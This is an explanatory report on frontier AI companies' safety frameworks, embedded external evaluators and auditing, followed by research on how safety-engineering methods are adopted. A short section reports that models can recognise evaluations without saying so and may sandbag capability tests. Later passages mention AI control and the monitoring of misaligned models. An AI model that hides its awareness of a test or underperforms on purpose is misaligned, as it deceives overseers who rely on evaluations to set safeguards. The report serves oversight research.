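Companies can withdraw a voluntary commitment as easily as they made it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks, including xAI's. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. The company also dropped specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

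The second version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third version refers only to "historical rates". It also lets the company consider how much risk a release would add compared with competitors' models. Some of these changes may be sensible corrections, but outsiders cannot tell because neither company explained them.

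From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training or deployment if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, removed the commitment to do this unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. It also said that evaluation results were often ambiguous, with evidence of danger too weak to persuade others to act. It added that governments had shown little interest in regulation, and that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for any single company to implement.

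The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had reached the same threshold, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. This reasoning is coherent, but if every leading company uses it at the same time, none of them has to stop. It also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the pause commitment. Such a commitment matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it ever had to pause.

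The third version kept some obligations. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and outsiders review parts of them. It has also asked governments to impose limits on all developers, which is consistent with its explanation, but a law may take years to pass.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluations can also lose their value as evidence while the policy stays the same. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 also showed that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

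A test of skill is harder to undermine in this way than a test of behaviour, because the model would have to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. But sandbagging would be particularly damaging under a safety framework, because a low score allows a company to release a model without stronger safeguards. Testers can train the model on the task to bring out a hidden skill, or look for signs of sandbagging in its reasoning and activations. Outsiders who can only prompt the finished product cannot do either.

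### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders should work inside AI companies. One is that models can recognize tests. Another is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The third is that safety often depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Tests of a finished model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident is a good argument for it.

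Companies had already tried deeper access on a small scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, and in May it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in METR's updated review.

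In September 2026, after the details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access. The company was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more of the terms and reports that Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike a bank with its examiners, however, Anthropic can choose its evaluators and send them away.

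OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ. METR, for example, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. The table compares them with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

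| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Any non-public information, and all results on unreleased models |

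Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages, where an evaluator might learn what staff were worried about. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

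Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. All three agreements in the table do let the evaluators explain how redactions affected their work, which goes beyond anything Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' published frameworks.

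In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR needed access to internal data to make that judgement, so outsiders reading a published framework could not have made it.

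The public cannot check it either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing.

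When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the full report. In a letter, White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, confirmed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of an earlier period. White also conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

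In December 2026 the US government set dates for outside auditing. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met officials from the Trump administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies have until 31 December to hire external auditors, and standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are therefore due to choose their auditors before they have agreed on the standards. The accord that sets these deadlines is not binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so missing one would not break the law.

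## What surveys and publication counts show about uptake

The practitioner studies of safety cases and of machine-learning security each covered one kind of work. Other studies have surveyed engineers in many industries about how they choose methods, or counted what universities and AI companies publish. These studies are broader than a single case, but they record what people remember, prefer or write, which may differ from what they do.

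### Systems methods for analysing accidents

Researchers in accident analysis largely agree that practitioners should use the systems approach, which holds that accidents arise from interactions between parts of a system and can happen even when no single part has failed. One of its most cited methods is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), published in 2004 by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. Analysts using STAMP treat safety as a problem of control and examine why the people, software and organisations that should have kept a system within safe limits did not.

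Suppose a car falls off a ferry's loading ramp because the operator raised the ramp too early. Investigators doing a traditional analysis look for the person or part that failed, and may stop at the operator. Investigators using STAMP also ask why the operator believed the ramp was empty. Perhaps a deckhand radioed "clear" but meant only the car deck. In that case every machine worked and both people followed the procedure, so the procedure needs to change.

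Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, interviewed 42 people in ten countries to find out why so few practitioners used systems methods to analyse accidents. The interviews averaged 70 minutes. Most of the 36 practitioners did not know STAMP or the two other leading systems methods. Only 23% of the practitioners who described how they kept up to date mentioned research literature, compared with all the researchers who answered. Practitioners relied more on colleagues, professional publications and conferences. Much of the material on systems methods was free online, so its price probably mattered less than where researchers had published it.

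The interviewees also had reasons not to adopt the methods, so better publicity would not have been enough. The table lists some of the main themes and how many interviewees in each group raised each one.

| Theme | Accident investigators (9) | Health and safety professionals (17) | Human factors specialists (10) | Researchers (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The need to hold someone accountable affects the analysis | 56% | 41% | 30% | 67% |
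| Methods are not designed for practitioners | 33% | 24% | 80% | 50% |
| Users want evidence that a method works | 11% | 35% | 60% | 50% |
| Company policy affects the analysis | 22% | 18% | 50% | 17% |
| Research is too conceptual | 56% | 12% | 30% | 17% |
| Researchers and practitioners communicate too little | 56% | 18% | 10% | 0% |

Accountability was the most common theme overall. One interviewee had worked where the main purpose of an analysis was to judge whether a prosecution would succeed. Another described managers who investigated accidents in their own departments and were reluctant to examine their own decisions. Researchers present the systems approach as better because it doesn't single out one culprit, but this makes it unsuitable for clients who need to identify one.

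Databases and regulatory requirements also favoured older methods. Some investigators had to enter their findings in databases organised by cause and effect, so they would have had to translate a systems analysis back into the terms it was meant to replace. One human factors specialist said that nuclear regulators specified which methods to use and were slow to change them.

Underwood and Waterson do not rank the obstacles by importance because their groups were small (five people make up 56% of the investigators) and they recruited whoever was available. They also found exceptions, including a national transport investigation agency that used two systems methods.

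Practitioners may have been right to hesitate. Underwood (2013), in *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, analysed a train derailment with STAMP, another systems method and a model based on the Swiss Cheese Model. In the Swiss Cheese Model, which many investigators already used, an accident happens when holes in successive layers of defence line up. The model based on it could also support a systems analysis, so the gap between research and practice may be smaller than advocates of newer methods suggest. Underwood also had six trainee investigators apply STAMP to a simulated accident, and they found that it did not meet their needs for ease of use or clear diagrams.

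Leveson's related method for finding hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has made more progress in standards. It applies the same theory before an accident. For each command in a system, such as raising the ferry's ramp, engineers ask what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it at the wrong time, or if it stopped too soon or went on too long. SAE International published a recommended practice for STPA in 2022, and the car standard ISO 21448 illustrates it in an informative annex, so STPA has reached the level of being named in guidance. Researchers have also tried it on frontier AI systems, but this doesn't show that AI companies use it. STPA may have gained acceptance more easily than STAMP because engineers use it before an accident, when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

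### What engineers want from a method

Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb consulted 29 safety experts for *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods* (2021), 11 in interviews and 18 in two focus groups. The researchers among them preferred comprehensive systems methods. Practitioners wanted methods that were easy to use and came with guidance and ready-made categories of error. Investigators and safety managers wanted broad coverage too, but with enough structure to guide the analysis.

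The focus groups tried out ideas from FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which traces how small, normal variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. Their example was a railway line closed for maintenance, where a signaller, a site controller and a handsignaller help keep trains away from the workers. Even participants with little or no experience of the method could identify dangerous combinations, and they saw that it could produce detailed recommendations. But some did not understand its concepts, and others found it slow and complicated. Complexity, one of Rogers's five attributes, can evidently put people off a method even when they see its value. The sample was narrow, since 15 of the 29 participants worked for one European rail agency.

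*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) reports a larger online survey, which received 124 responses in the summer of 2017, 93 of them complete. Respondents worked in aerospace, cars, railways and other industries. They most valued expert opinion, experience from earlier projects and case reports as sources for safety decisions. In each of the seven application areas covered, at least half of the respondents thought the available methods and standards were only slightly adequate or not adequate.

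Other answers make the demand for new research less clear. Respondents did not agree on whether established techniques, such as fault tree analysis, had become too difficult to apply to complex new technology. An engineer can evidently be unhappy with the standards for self-driving cars and still see no reason to give up fault trees. The 58 respondents who gave an opinion on formal methods typically expected them to have a medium positive effect.

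The survey also gives only moderate support to the idea that decisions depend entirely on cost. About 36% of respondents said that economic factors often had a strong influence on how their projects handled hazards, while 48% said this happened rarely or occasionally. People who work in safety may underestimate how often cost determines decisions, especially if managers make those decisions elsewhere. Gleirscher and Nyokabi recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media groups, and estimate that between 0.1% and 5% of people in each channel responded. The respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most engineers.

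Engineers' survey answers may also differ from what they do at work. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, propose comparing the practice an organisation desires, the practice its procedures require, and the practice an observer sees. For example, a maker of hospital beds might want no software update ever to release a side rail by accident. Its procedure requires a second engineer to review each update for hazards, but the engineer signs a whole month's reviews on the last Friday. A checklist might help the engineer follow the procedure, but it would not help if the engineer already did so and the procedure scheduled the review after the update had gone out.

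Osborne and colleagues suspect that many attempts to improve safety engineering fail because people fix one mismatch without checking for the others, though they admit that their evidence is anecdotal. Their paper describes a way to study practice and illustrates it with military software, so it does not measure how common each mismatch is. It does weaken the case for treating a requirement in a standard as proof of a technique's merit. Osborne and colleagues point out that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends techniques based on its committee's expert judgement rather than empirical data.

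### Research that nobody has evaluated

Papers that propose a new method often do not show whether it works. Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010) classified two years of papers from a British conference on system safety in *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*. A few papers reported observations and evaluated them well. Many more offered guidance that nobody had evaluated, and most of these gave too little information for anyone to evaluate it later.

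The lack of information is the more serious fault. An untested method may still be good, but if the paper does not specify who should use it, on what kind of system and what it should improve, nobody can test it. Rae and colleagues therefore proposed a minimum set of properties that published guidance should have.

This shortage of evaluation is hard to fix because cautious companies wait for a method to build a track record, which it can do only if companies use it. In Underwood and Waterson's interviews, 38% of participants raised the need for empirical validation, and consultants wanted a track record they could show to clients. Researchers could address this by testing methods themselves, perhaps in simulated projects, but that would not persuade everyone. One safety professional admitted that speed and familiarity mattered more than validity.

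The 2010 study covers a single conference, and later work does not show whether the situation has improved. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examines papers from 2010 to 2019, but it concerns the validation of safety models and does not repeat the earlier count. Two of the three 2010 researchers returned to the subject in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020), which argues that a lack of empirical progress was making safety science stagnate. It calls for researchers to describe how people work before prescribing changes.

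Osborne and colleagues repeat another of this group's complaints, about papers that present a variant of an existing method and evaluate it only by showing how it could have prevented a famous accident. This is a weak test because the analyst already knows what went wrong. A fairer test would give the method to engineers who do not know the outcome and compare their findings with those of a group using an older method.

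### What AI companies publish

Researchers have also counted papers from AI companies, where the people who develop a safety technique often work for the organisation that could use it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identified 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers put each paper in one category, then considered whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product would give companies a reason to do more work in each category.

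| Area | Papers | What Delaney and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of using human feedback | 31 | Companies would probably keep working on it |
| Interpretability | 19 | The same |
| Robustness | 10 | The same |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | The same |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Somewhat more work |
| Honest AI | 3 | Somewhat more work |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Somewhat more work |
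| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Somewhat more work |
| Safety by design (systems with stronger built-in guarantees) | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a fault for study) | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Continued neglect |

They expected companies to neglect three areas, each for a different reason. Publishing work on a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public and might make a company easier to sue if it had known about a danger. When several companies' AI systems cause harm together, it may be hard to tell which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent the harm. Safety by design would require long-term research into alternatives to deep learning, the method behind all the leading models.

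As of 2026, the prediction about model organisms looks the weakest. Anthropic still trains models to misbehave in order to study them, including the one on which it tested natural language autoencoders. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic's researchers pioneered this approach and might continue it despite the company's incentives. The prediction about control looks better, since OpenAI now describes a layered system for monitoring its own agents. Safety by design has not visibly displaced other approaches, since the safeguards that companies describe are still mostly ways to train, test and monitor deep-learning models. These are individual examples, and measuring how much the balance has changed would require a new count with the same rules.

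The count of zero for multi-agent safety was misleading from the start. Google DeepMind had published relevant work, including a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed it, in some cases because the title lacked the right keywords. The search also could not find research that companies did not publish.

Even a perfect count of papers would have been a poor guide to uptake. Interpretability had twice as many papers as safety evaluations, but evaluations have had much more influence on company policies and the law. Control had no papers, but at least one company now practises it. Human feedback was the exception, with both the most papers and the widest use.

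In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They divided the credit for joint papers, so a company with half of a paper's authors got credit for half of the paper and half of its citations.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
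| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses and harms | 4% | 6% |

The last row covers subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. On misinformation, the universities had 53 papers and the companies eight. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release and neglect what happens afterwards. They attribute this to commercial incentives and to a belief that the greatest danger comes from the model itself. Their counts fit both explanations but cannot establish a motive.

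Work that is rarely published may also be common in practice. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although AI companies screen requests to their products all the time. Companies have good reasons to say little about this work, since the details could help attackers, competitors or people suing them. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to data from AI systems in use, which would help them assess how well such filters work.

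The data appear to omit the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total in the study from 17,709 citations by about 73%. The paper is also one of the best-documented cases of alignment research changing a product. Strauss and colleagues disclosed the omission in a footnote.

Counts also depend on which list of publications they use. Strauss and colleagues credit Google and DeepMind together with 969 papers, while a smaller count, *safety blogs*, took 233 publications from DeepMind's own index, which begins in 2023. *Safety blogs* used a language model to sort publications into safety and capabilities by title alone. That method would struggle with research on training from human feedback, which belongs in both categories.

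Counting the papers that standards cite would measure uptake in engineering more directly, but it would still miss a lot because standards often cite other standards. For example, a count based on the publications listed in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 would include none from universities.

### Can experts pick useful research in advance?

Funders and research managers have to choose among proposals before anyone does the work, so they cannot wait for citations. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make such choices the way experienced AI safety researchers do. The researchers scored proposals for experiments, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. This left 92 pairs of proposals, each with one preferred over the other.

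An experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error puts the model's score anywhere from about 50% to 69%, so the model may have been little better than guessing. Even experienced researchers would disagree with the preferred choice almost a quarter of the time, although the test leaves out the cases that people felt unsure about.

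A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that the model had used little computation and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores.

Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers' preferences. They do not follow the proposals to find out whether the experiments worked, made a model safer or produced results that a company used. Experts can agree and still be wrong, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team was about sparse autoencoders. To test foresight, someone would have to record the experts' choices, fund both proposals in each pair, and check several years later which results developers had used.
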